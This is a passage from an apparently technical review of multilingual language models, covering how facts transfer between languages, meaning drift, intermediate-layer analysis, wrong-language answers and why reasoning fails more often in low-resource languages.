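Gaber and colleagues next forced matching tokens to share part of their embeddings. The embeddings in the smaller model have 960 numbers, so sharing 20% means that 192 of them are always the same for both tokens. They did this for the two copies of English, and also for English and Arabic after replacing the Arabic words with English ones:

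| Share of the embedding in common (%) | Two copies of English (%) | English and translated Arabic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 82.7 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 95.8 | 9.6 |
| 99 | 99.1 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 12.6 |

Most of what the model learns in one copy of English becomes available in the other once the shared part of each embedding passes a threshold somewhere between 20% and 50%. With Arabic, sharing half of each embedding had almost no effect, so the threshold does not apply to real languages in general.

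Fully sharing a few common tokens also worked for the copies of English. Sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of all text, raised the score to 59.9%. When the researchers shared 8% of the vocabulary, the score was 66.9% if those tokens covered 69% of the text and 51.7% if they covered 47%. The frequency of the shared tokens therefore matters as well as their number. The same approach failed for Arabic, where replacing only the tokens that had a direct English match gave a score of 1.6%.

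Matching tokens can also start with identical embeddings that then change freely during training, which gave a score of 78.6%. Gaber and colleagues conclude that training drives matched tokens apart, although their similarity was still 0.94 at the end. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* found that the same method let a model learn several copies of English as efficiently as one. That experiment measured prediction error, and small differences between the copies may affect prediction error less than they affect recall of particular facts.

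### Code-switching and alignment

Developers can try to link languages without changing the tokens by code-switching, which replaces some words in a training text with their translations. Gaber and colleagues tried nine combinations of how many documents to alter and how many words to replace. The best English–Arabic score was 2.2%, and more replacement did not reliably help. In the two copies of English, heavy code-switching raised the score to 71.8%, probably because every English token has an exact counterpart in the other copy, while the right Arabic word depends on grammar and context.

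Activation alignment adds a second training goal, which rewards the model for representing matching passages in two languages similarly. This method reached at most 2.5%. The test was imperfect because the researchers had translations of whole documents but not of individual sentences, so they cut each document and its translation into the same number of pieces and assumed that the pieces matched.

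But imprecise matching cannot be the whole explanation. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* tested alignment on copies of English, where every match is exact. Alignment had no measurable benefit with two copies, but removed more than 80% of the extra error with six or eight. The study offers no firm explanation for this difference.

In the same study, models also trained on passages that were each followed by the same passage in another copy. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two copies this did not help them learn the rest of the text more efficiently. With eight copies, it helped a 1-billion-parameter model, but only when these translation examples made up at least half of the training data.

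This limits what one can conclude from Blum and colleagues' success with events that appear in both languages. Their two languages always shared the names of people, cities and years, which the models could use to link facts, whereas the copies of English shared no such names. Parallel data may therefore work much better when two languages already share some meaningful tokens.

### Word-wise translation

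Since separate tokens were the obstacle, Gaber and colleagues tried representing Arabic text with English tokens. Their method, word-wise translation, replaces each Arabic word with an English one but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. For example, one Arabic sentence becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge".

The dictionary has 11 million entries and covers 99.7% of the words in the Arabic corpus. The system spells the remaining words in Latin letters. If two Arabic words have the same English translation, the system adds a number to one of the translations, as in "dog1", so that a program can convert the text back to Arabic. A user would still read and write ordinary Arabic.

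| Languages | Parameters | Original script (%) | Word-wise translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 | 23.3 |

These gains are much larger than those from code-switching or alignment, and too large to be explained by random variation. For the smaller English–Arabic model, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 7.5 to 16.1 points. Transfer was stronger from Arabic to English (17.9%) than from English to Arabic (7.3%). Gaber and colleagues attribute this difference to the many English tokens that never appear in the translated Arabic.

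On the curve that allows for diminishing returns, the improved model's w is only 0.49%, so a thousand Arabic readings are worth about five English ones. A score of 12.6% therefore does not mean that eight Arabic readings can replace one English reading. The first few readings teach the most, and on that curve five provide about a quarter of the gain from a thousand. Word-wise translation does better on both calculations, but the remaining separation looks much larger from w than from the score.

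Sharing tokens helped only when the tokens had the same meaning. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary, so that Arabic words became unrelated English words, the score fell to 3.0%. When all the Arabic words were spelled in Latin letters but not translated, the score was −0.3%. In another test, the two copies of English used the same set of tokens with their meanings scrambled, and the score was no better than with separate tokens.

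The method makes the model slower and more expensive to run because translated Arabic needs about 30% more tokens than ordinary Arabic. The model also does not distinguish between output languages, so a separate system has to set the language in advance. Leaving 1% of each token's embedding unshared could solve this problem with a slight loss of transfer. The researchers tested only pairs of languages, so it is unclear how many languages could share English tokens before they interfered with each other.

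#### Skills may transfer where facts do not

Earlier research seemed to show that shared tokens hardly matter. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) created a "Fake-English" by shifting every character code, so that it shared no characters with real text. A bilingual version of BERT, an early language model, still transferred skills between languages without shared tokens. Gaber and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing structure from facts. A model can arrange two languages in similar ways, which may be enough to transfer a skill, without connecting a particular name in one language to the same name in the other.

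That distinction is reasonable, but skills also do not always transfer without shared tokens. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and controlled which tokens the languages shared. They taught the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in the second language. In Arabic, models with no shared tokens scored 32.9%, about the same as guessing among the three options. Sharing tokens with different meanings raised accuracy to 49.4%, and sharing tokens with similar meanings raised it to 61.1%.

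Shared meaning was therefore the most useful here too, even though tokens with shared meaning made up only 10% to 20% of the text. But Kallini and colleagues found that any token sharing helped, while Gaber and colleagues' shuffled dictionary barely improved fact recall. Judging sentences may need only a rough match between languages, whereas to recall where Arqous comes from, the model must identify one particular name.

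### Comparing the two explanations

Blum and colleagues attribute the separation between languages to the benefit a model gets from recognising which language it is processing. Gaber and colleagues attribute it to the lack of tokens that mean the same thing in both languages. These explanations overlap, because separate tokens make a language extremely easy to recognise.

Separate tokens also make the language useful for predicting the answer, even when the content is balanced across languages. In Blum and colleagues' data, "Sheffield" is the same token in both languages, so the language helps predict it only if Sheffield is more common in one of them. In the two copies of English, the answer is a different token in each copy, so the model must distinguish the copies to predict the right token, even if both contain exactly the same documents. The failure of transfer between identical copies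 is therefore consistent with Blum and colleagues' account.

The tests with scrambled meanings and Latin spelling are harder to explain on that account. Both removed the separate vocabulary that reveals the language immediately, and neither helped. A model could still recognise the language from a few tokens in sequence, so the language was not truly hard to extract. But the results suggest that hiding the language is not enough, and that a model also needs shared words to build a connection. Blum and colleagues' lower-case experiment had such words, because the names and answers stayed the same.

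Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed five models with about 30 billion parameters or more. They adjusted for the model, the difficulty of each source language's questions, and how well the model understood the language of the question. A correct answer was 12 points more likely on *ECLeKTic*, and 13 points more likely on another test of local knowledge, when the question was in a language with the same script as the source language. Being in the same language family made no significant difference. This evidence from large models does not settle why a fact learned in one language may not be recalled in another.

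A shared script makes languages harder to distinguish and also gives them more tokens in common, so this result fits both explanations. Names account for a small part of the 12-point difference. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave three of the models the main name from the question in its original language, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average if the scripts differed and by 0.5 points otherwise. The translated questions may also be less clear when they cross scripts.

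Large models may also store facts less separately by language. Piratla and colleagues found that averaging several answers narrowed the gap between languages, which should not happen if the facts were as separate as in Gaber and colleagues' models. They also found that when a model was more confident in its source-language answer, its answers in other languages matched that answer more often.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Gaber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, which is small for a model of that size, and controlled every mention of the facts they invented. Commercial models train on much more text, which may state a supposedly local fact in several languages. They may also link languages through names, quotations and translations that the controlled experiments left out. The equivalence scores are therefore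 a poor estimate of how much knowledge a current model transfers between languages, but they are good evidence that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee transfer.

### What equal shares cannot repair

Gaber and colleagues trained each of their bilingual models on equal amounts of two languages. Facts still hardly transferred between English and Arabic, and they did not transfer at all between two copies of English with separate tokens. Equal amounts of data can give a model more chances to learn a fact directly in each language, but they do not connect what it learns in one language to the other.

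Even if a corpus contains as much Tamil as English, it may mention Chennai mostly in Tamil and Chicago mostly in English. According to Blum and colleagues, this difference in topics makes a model more likely to separate the languages, however much text there is in each. Removing the difference completely would also have a drawback, because the language of a question sometimes helps show which country's laws or customs the person is asking about.

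If the training data states a fact only in English, extra Tamil text on other subjects could help the model understand a Tamil question without giving it the answer. The model needs either Tamil text that states the fact or a stronger connection between the two languages.

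## How meaning shifts between languages inside a model and in its output

Even when a model connects two languages, meaning can change on the way from one to the other. Researchers use the word "drift" for three different things:

- A word and its translation can have different neighbours inside a model. "Lady", for example, may be close to "religious" in Spanish but not in German.
- A text can change its meaning when a model writes it from a prompt in another language, so that a story about failure becomes one about success.
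- An answer can switch to the wrong language but keep its meaning, as when a model answers a Chinese question correctly in English.

Semantic drift is an unintended change of meaning between equivalent inputs or outputs in different languages. Only the changed story clearly fits this definition. Different neighbours may reflect real differences between languages, and a correct answer in English has kept its meaning.

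### Words with different neighbours

*Semantic Drift in Multilingual Representations* (Beinborn and Choenni, 2020) introduced the term "multilingual semantic drift" for differences between a word's neighbours and those of its translation. Linguists already used "semantic drift" for changes in a word's meaning over time, such as German *Gift*, which once meant something given and now means poison. Even an exact translation rarely has all the same associations. For example, Spanish *pupila* translates "pupil" only in the sense of the pupil of an eye.

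Beinborn and Choenni studied a model that places words from many languages in one shared space. For each word on a list of about 200, they measured its similarity to every other word on the list, which gives the word a profile. They did the same for its translations and calculated how strongly the profiles correlate. The drift of a word is

drift = average correlation within language groups − average correlation between groups

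Suppose the profiles for "dog" correlate at 0.8 between Spanish and Portuguese, at 0.7 between German and Dutch, and at 0.5 on average between the two groups. The average correlation within groups is 0.75, so the drift is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

Much of this drift reflects real differences between the languages. Beinborn and Choenni used only the profiles to build a family tree of languages, which was about 53% closer to a reference tree than random trees were. But some of the drift comes from flaws in the model. The nearest French neighbour of both "left" and "right" was *gauche*, which means "left". Beinborn and Choenni suggested that unbalanced training text may exaggerate the differences between languages, but did not test this. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) applied a version of their method to 81 languages in mBERT and XLM-R.

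*Double Trouble*, which found that a second language changes how a model represents English, used 40 models of 310 million parameters, trained on English alone or on equal parts of English and one of eight other languages. To compare two models, the researchers aligned their representations using 3,000 common English words. They then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell between 50 pairs of opposites, such as where "wedding dress" fell between red and white. English-only models with different random starting points provided a baseline:

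| Kept equal between the two models | English documents | Median difference above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 |

A difference of zero would mean that the second language had no more effect than a new random start. The difference remained when both models had trained on the same amount of English, so a shortage of English cannot fully explain it. But the bilingual model had trained for twice as long in that comparison, and when total training was equal, it had trained on half as much English, so neither comparison rules out both longer training and less English as explanations. The study also used equal shares of the two languages, so it does not link the differences to language imbalance.

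### Reading a model's intermediate layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer updates the representation of every token, and the model normally turns only the last layer's result into a prediction. The logit lens, a method from 2020, makes predictions from earlier layers too:

1. Give the model a question and take the representation of the last token after one of the layers.
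2. Multiply it by the matrix that the model uses after its final layer. This gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens.
4. Record the probability or rank of the correct answer in each language, then repeat for the other layers.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the scores after layer 20 were 2 for the English word "Ottawa", 1 for the Chinese word for Ottawa, and 0 for the Chinese word for Toronto. The probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%, so the answer at that layer would be correct but in English.

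Several words may express the same idea, so a single token is a poor guide to it. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) therefore added up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages.

### From the right concept to the wrong word

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow factual questions through Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M. They also measured how similar the models' representations were for three kinds of question pairs in different languages: the same question, questions about the capitals of two different countries, and questions about different things, such as a capital and an official language. In Llama 2, they found these stages:

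- Around layer 9, the representations start to depend on what the question asks for, such as a capital.
- From layer 12, they also depend on the particular answer. The correct answer rises in the rankings, both in English and in the language of the question.
- From layer 28, the English answer falls while the answer in the language of the question keeps rising. Representations of the same question in two languages, which had a similarity of about 0.8 in the middle layers, become less alike.

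BLOOM went through the same stages, with the final change at layer 19. Both models therefore handle a fact in much the same way in every language until they convert the answer into the output language.

The conversion can go wrong. Wang and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. The correct answer rose through the middle layers as usual, but an incorrect one overtook it in the final layers.

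When Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in its middle layers, but 多伦多 (Toronto) then overtook 渥太华, the Chinese name for Ottawa, and became the answer. This may be because Toronto appears more often than Ottawa in Chinese text about Canada, but outside researchers cannot check because Llama 2's training corpus is not public.

If the final layers cause such errors, bypassing them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear function for each language, fitted to questions the model already answered correctly. This change corrected the Canada answer and raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The result is stronger evidence than the rankings because the experiment changed the model's computation. But the change removed only about 15% of each model's errors, so faulty conversion in the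 final layers is probably not the main cause of wrong answers.

The middle layers also do not simply hold a finished English answer that needs translating. When Wang and colleagues translated the highest-ranked tokens from the layer where the bypass begins, only 13.9% of Llama 2's answers were correct. Some of those tokens may have been word fragments or already partly converted into the other language.

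### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Wang and colleagues identified the language of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer. For Chinese questions, these tended to be English words in Llama 2's middle and upper layers, and a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German words in BLOOM's. This difference is consistent with English making up a much larger share of Llama 2's training data than of BLOOM's, but the models also differ in size and tokenizer.

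Models with similar numbers of parameters show the same pattern. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to translate words between languages other than English. English words still had fairly high probabilities inside Llama 2, but were less prominent in Aya-23 and least prominent in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models on Chinese fill-in-the-blank questions. Both favoured English in their intermediate layers before shifting to Chinese, but English probabilities were generally lower in the model trained on multilingual data than in the one whose only multilingual text was parallel data (texts with the same meaning in two or more languages).

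However, how much English researchers find depends on their method. Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens, which turns representations into words, with a method that groups a model's representations of ordinary text by language and checks which group a new representation resembles most. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens showed a strong preference for English in layers where the grouping method already showed a preference for the language of the question. The two methods often gave different results, even for the same representation.

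This weakens the popular claim that multilingual models "think in English". The logit lens uses a matrix made for the final layer, and it may show English because that matrix easily produces English words. The grouping method is also biased because it relies on whatever distinguishes the languages, possibly including their scripts. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) treats logit-lens results as "suggestive rather than causal evidence", which seems right.

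#### Changing the share of English

To isolate the effect of each language's share of the training data, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025). They varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, divided the rest equally among the other four languages, and used tokenizers built from equal amounts of each language. They also trained a model without any English.

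They then trained a second network to break each model's processing into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. For each feature, they calculated how evenly it responds to the five languages:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

where each p is one language's share of the text passages that activate the feature. A feature that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds to a single language scores 0.

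The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end at every share of English tested, including zero. A shared middle space therefore does not depend on English dominating the training data. The experiment does not show whether a larger share of English makes that space more English-like, and it did not measure how the models' factual consistency changed with the share of English.

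Harrasse and colleagues trace failures in other languages partly to weak features in the late layers, which supports Wang and colleagues' account. But they also found problems earlier in the model. Even a balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers had to reassemble the words before processing their meaning.

### Measuring changes of meaning in generated text

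To find out whether a model's output has changed meaning, researchers often turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model, as Xing and colleagues did with factual answers. They then measure the angle between two embeddings:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here, x · y is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows in space. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If one text has the embedding (3, 4) and the other (4, 3), the calculation is

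x · y = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24

|x| = |y| = √(3² + 4²) = 5

drift = 1 − 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.04

If the second embedding were (4, −3), the similarity would be 0 and the drift would be 1.

*Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to stories that four models wrote from 414 proverbs. It compared stories prompted by the original proverb with stories prompted by a version in another language, covering 15 languages in all. The drift was modest in all four models, and the stories usually kept the proverb's lesson.

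Story pairs with low scores can still differ greatly, though. For "More haste, less speed", one story was about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails, while its counterpart taught the same lesson through a café worker who stays calm and succeeds. Among 500 highly ranked pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85, 96% differed in which characters acted and which were acted upon.

That percentage does not measure how common such changes are, because Alshaalan and colleagues chose the pairs partly because their roles changed. As with factual answers, researchers would also need to know how much the stories vary within one language.

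The measure can also show drift where there is none. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.47 between "emphasize" and its direct Dutch translation, *beklemtonen*, which would count as a drift of 0.53. Scores may be especially unreliable for low-resource languages if the embedding model was trained on little text in them. A high drift score for Tamil could then come from the embedding model rather than the model that wrote the answer.

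### Answers in the wrong language

A model can understand a question and still answer in the wrong language. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied this in systems that retrieve relevant documents and give them to the model with the question. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of 1,000 questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the retrieved passages.

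These are Llama 3's results on one of the sets, HotpotQA. Word overlap compares each answer with a reference answer in the language of the question. The last column gives the overlap after Li and colleagues translated answers in the wrong language back into that language:

| Language of question | Passages | Answers in the right language (%) | Word overlap | Word overlap after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
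| Chinese | Chinese | 92.0 | 0.341 | – |
| Chinese | English | 68.4 | 0.182 | 0.263 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 95.4 | 0.366 | – |
| Arabic | English | 85.4 | 0.294 | 0.331 |
| Russian | Russian | 89.5 | 0.373 | – |
| Russian | English | 80.2 | 0.333 | 0.388 |

Many of the answers in the wrong language were still correct. An English answer shares almost no words with a Chinese reference, so its overlap before translation should be close to zero. On that assumption, the Chinese results imply that the switched answers had an average overlap of about 0.26 after translation, compared with 0.27 for answers already in Chinese. The gap was larger in Arabic (0.25 compared with 0.34) and Russian (0.28 compared with 0.42).

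Li and colleagues also sorted switched answers by type. In about 55% to 74% of cases, the main difference was the spelling or form of a name, with the meaning unchanged. Most of the others were too broad, too narrow or about something slightly different, or had faulty reasoning. GPT-4o graded Llama 3's answers without regard to language and marked 46% to 63% correct, but those figures seem to cover all answers, including those in the right language.

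Li and colleagues conclude that the models understand the material but fail to keep to the right language. This is only partly convincing because, with English passages, translation recovered only about half of the lost word overlap in Chinese and Arabic. The English passages probably also made the answers worse in other ways.

The model often switched languages partway through an answer, after it had begun reasoning in the right one. Worked examples improved the answers but made switching more common. When Chinese questions came with English passages, 88.3% of the answers were in Chinese without worked examples, compared with 68.4% with them.

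Slightly raising the scores of Chinese tokens and lowering those of other languages during generation increased the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%. Word overlap rose to 0.306, higher than with translation. These results support the idea that much of the problem arises during word selection.

When the models switched language, they usually switched to English, even if neither the question nor the passages were in English. On one set of questions, more than 90% of Llama 3's wrong-language answers to Russian questions with Chinese passages were in English. There were exceptions. For example, 24.4% of Qwen2.5's wrong-language answers to Arabic questions with Russian passages were in English on one set.

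Li and colleagues attribute the preference for English to how often English tokens appear in pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not compare models trained on different shares of English. Post-training could also be responsible, since many of the examples that teach models to answer questions are in English.

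## Why reasoning fails more often in some languages

Qwen3 1.7B, a small reasoning model, was asked in Korean how much shorter a candle would be after burning from 1:00 PM to 5:00 PM if it got 2 centimetres shorter every hour. The answer is 8 centimetres. The model misread "every hour" as "every minute", then did the arithmetic correctly, converting four hours to 240 minutes and calculating 480 centimetres.

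The example comes from *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* by Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025). They wanted to know how much of the difference between languages comes from misreading questions and how much from worse reasoning. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer, and Kang and colleagues divide their work into three stages:

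1. Understanding: the model works out what the question means, often by translating it into English in the trace.
2. Reasoning: it solves the problem in the trace.
3. Writing the answer: it gives the result in the language of the question.

The traces were mostly in English in all the models they tested, whatever the language of the question.

### Measuring the three stages

Kang and colleagues measured the effect of understanding by beginning the trace with a correct English translation of the question, worded as if the model had produced it. The original question stayed in the prompt. They measured errors in writing the answer by taking the answer from the trace instead of the final response. They could not correct the reasoning itself, so they attributed to reasoning whatever the other two changes did not explain.

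The calculation uses a model's accuracy in one language under four conditions:

- S₀ is the accuracy without any help.
- S_U is the accuracy with the English translation.
- S_T is the accuracy when the answer comes from the trace.
- S_UT is the accuracy with both changes.

The gap is the model's unaided accuracy in its best language minus S₀. The three stages contribute to it as follows:

understanding = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

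writing = ½ [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − writing

The first two formulas average the gain from making a change alone and the gain from making it on top of the other change, because the two effects may overlap. Negative values for understanding or writing count as zero.

Kang and colleagues took most of their problems from *PolyMath* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which has 125 problems at each of four levels of difficulty in 18 languages. On the easiest level, Qwen3 4B solved 29.3% of the problems in Swahili and 96.5% in English, its best language. Swahili accuracy was 31.7% when the answer came from the trace, 88.0% with the English translation, and 90.1% with both. The contributions are

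gap = 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2

understanding = ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

writing = ½ [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Understanding therefore accounts for 87% of the Swahili gap, reasoning for 10% and writing for 3%. The same calculation gives quite different results in other languages:

| Language | Accuracy (%) | With English translation (%) | Gap (points) | Due to understanding (%) | Due to reasoning (%) | Due to writing (%) |
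|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 67.2 | 87 | 10 | 3 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 | 26.6 | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 91.5 | 11.2 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 8.5 | 22 | 78 | 0 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding cause most of the gap. Their overall figures give more weight to languages with larger gaps, and Swahili alone makes up at least 44% of the combined gap on this test. Their conclusion therefore applies mainly to low-resource languages. The formula attributes most of the German gap to reasoning, but faults in the test questions are a likelier cause.

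Results on harder problems also suggest that Qwen3 4B reads Swahili poorly. From the easiest problems to the medium ones, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 74.7% in English but rose from 29.3% to 45.6% in Swahili. Words make up 97% of the text in the easiest problems but only 44% in the medium ones, where the rest is formulas. A model that can read formulas but reads Swahili poorly would show this pattern. The two levels also had different translators, which may affect the comparison.

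Larger models were better at Swahili even when they were no better at English:

| Model | English (%) | Swahili (%) | Swahili with English translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |

Once translation had removed most of the misunderstandings, the smallest model had trouble writing the answer. Its trace contained the correct answer 79.5% of the time, but its final response was correct only 67.7% of the time.

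Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations from a language into English correlated at 0.95 with its performance on problems in that language, measured relative to its best language. This fits the same explanation, although more training text in a language would probably improve both.

### Translating only some questions

If misreading is the main problem, a model may need a translation only for questions it is likely to misread. Kang and colleagues built a system for this, called selective translation:

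1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. A small detector examines the model's representation of the last token in the trace and predicts whether the model understood the question. Its training examples of misunderstanding are questions that the model got wrong alone but right with a translation.
3. If the detector predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English. The model then starts again with the translation at the beginning of its trace.

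On the easiest *PolyMath* problems, selective translation raised Qwen3 4B's average accuracy across ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, and translating every question raised it to 89.4%. The selective system translated 19.3% of the questions, including 86.4% of those in Swahili and 1.6% of those in English.

Most of this benefit was possible without a detector. Swahili and Telugu are two of the ten languages, so translating all the questions in only those two would also mean translating a fifth of the questions. Kang and colleagues' figures imply that this rule would average 87.8% accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, it would have scored 74.9%, compared with 74.3% for selective translation and 76.5% for translating everything.

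The detector is more useful when developers do not know in advance which languages a model understands poorly. For example, it detected many failures in Wolof, a language it was not trained on. But it adds little when a model already understands most questions. With GPT-OSS 20B, selective translation raised average accuracy on the mathematics problems only from 88.0% to 88.9% and did not help on the science questions.

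The system also takes longer because the model answers some questions twice. With Qwen3 4B, the average time per mathematics question rose from 2.45 to 3.30 seconds. Checking the trace after its first 2,048 tokens gave nearly the same accuracy (87.6%), so the model does not always need to finish an attempt that is going wrong. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) removes the separate detector and trains the reasoning model to call a translator when its reasoning is unreliable.

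### What the stage calculation leaves open

The traces in Kang and colleagues' experiments were already in English. The results show that a model can reason about as well after a Swahili question as after an English one if it also gets the English text, but not how well it reasons in Swahili. A model trained to reason in the user's language might fail at a different stage.

The share assigned to reasoning is also a remainder, so it includes random variation, faulty questions and any misunderstanding that the translation did not correct. The translation may also do more than help the model understand the question. With the English text at the start of its trace, the model no longer has to return to the Swahili prompt to check a number or a condition. The added wording itself does not seem to help, since adding it to English questions lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 95.2%. Other wordings led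 to the same conclusion.

A training experiment also provides evidence that understanding the question matters. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained some versions of Qwen3 8B to reason in English and others to reason in the language of the question. Among those that reasoned in English, the version trained on English questions solved 35.9% of the corrected MGSM mathematics problems in Swahili, and the version trained on Swahili questions solved 89.7%. Since both reasoned in English, the language of reasoning cannot explain the difference. The version trained on Swahili questions probably learned to read Swahili mathematics problems.

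*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) identified features in Gemma 2 9B that are linked to reasoning in English or Spanish. Strengthening these features while the model solved problems in languages such as Thai and Korean closed 25% to 33% of the gap without any translation. This suggests that some of the gap arises during reasoning, although the features may also help the model process the question.

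Reasoning may also work differently when the trace is not in English. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) studied four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and kept each trace in the language of the question. On the corrected MGSM problems, traces with more self-checking were more likely to lead to a correct answer in English, but less likely to in Swahili and Telugu.

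A model may check its work more often because it has not understood the question, so that correlation does not show that checking causes mistakes. Accuracy was 39 points lower for Bengali traces in which the model questioned or reinterpreted the problem statement than for those in which it did not. Kang and colleagues saw similar signs of confusion in English traces after a model had misread a question.

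### Reasoning that does not support the answer

A model can also give the right answer after faulty reasoning, and accuracy scores do not detect this. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in about 65,000 reasoning traces from six models, all much larger than the models this report covers. The models answered multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly about history and politics.

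They translated each trace into English, removed its final answer, and had another model choose the option that the remaining steps supported. If this was not the option the original model had chosen, or if the steps supported no option, they counted a mismatch. These are the results for Qwen3 32B without its extended reasoning mode:

| Language | Accuracy (%) | Mismatches, all answers (%) | Mismatches, correct answers (%) | Mismatches, wrong answers (%) |
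|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 83.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Ukrainian | 80.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Arabic | 79.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Hindi | 78.5 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| Korean | 78.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 18.8 |

Ovalle and colleagues report at least twice as many mismatches in languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish. Korean accounts for much of this difference. Without it, the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 2.2, depending on the model.

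Korean accounts for even more of the evidence that models get answers right for the wrong reasons more often in some languages. Among correct answers, the six models had mismatch rates of 6.3% to 8.9% in Korean and at most 2.7% in every other language. Most of the mismatches in Hindi and Arabic were in wrong answers.

The Korean figures may partly reflect errors in translation or judging. The reported translation check covered only 30 Spanish examples, and the judging model agreed with human annotators in just 15 of 24 cases. At least one of the study's published examples looks like the judge's mistake. In it, a trace about population growth rules out option A and supports option D, which the original model chose. The judge gave the reasons for D but answered A, so the study counted the trace as a mismatch.

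These results are compatible with the small share that Kang and colleagues attributed to writing the answer, because a model can accurately copy an answer from a trace that doesn't justify it. Kang and colleagues compared the answer in the trace with the one in the final response, while Ovalle and colleagues tested whether the steps justified the answer.

The trace may also leave out some of the reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut traces short to test whether models could reach the answer without writing out all the steps. They often could on easier problems in languages with plenty of data, but much less often in low-resource languages. The unwritten reasoning behind an incomplete English trace may therefore be better than that behind an equally incomplete Swahili one.

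### Gaps that appear only in longer puzzles

A test of fixed difficulty can miss differences between languages if it is too easy or too hard. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using five kinds of puzzle whose length can be changed. In one, a merchant makes a series of deals, each of which multiplies the merchant's wealth by one number and then adds another. The puzzle lists the deals out of order, and the model has to work out the final wealth. A puzzle with hundreds of deals uses the same few sentences as a short one.

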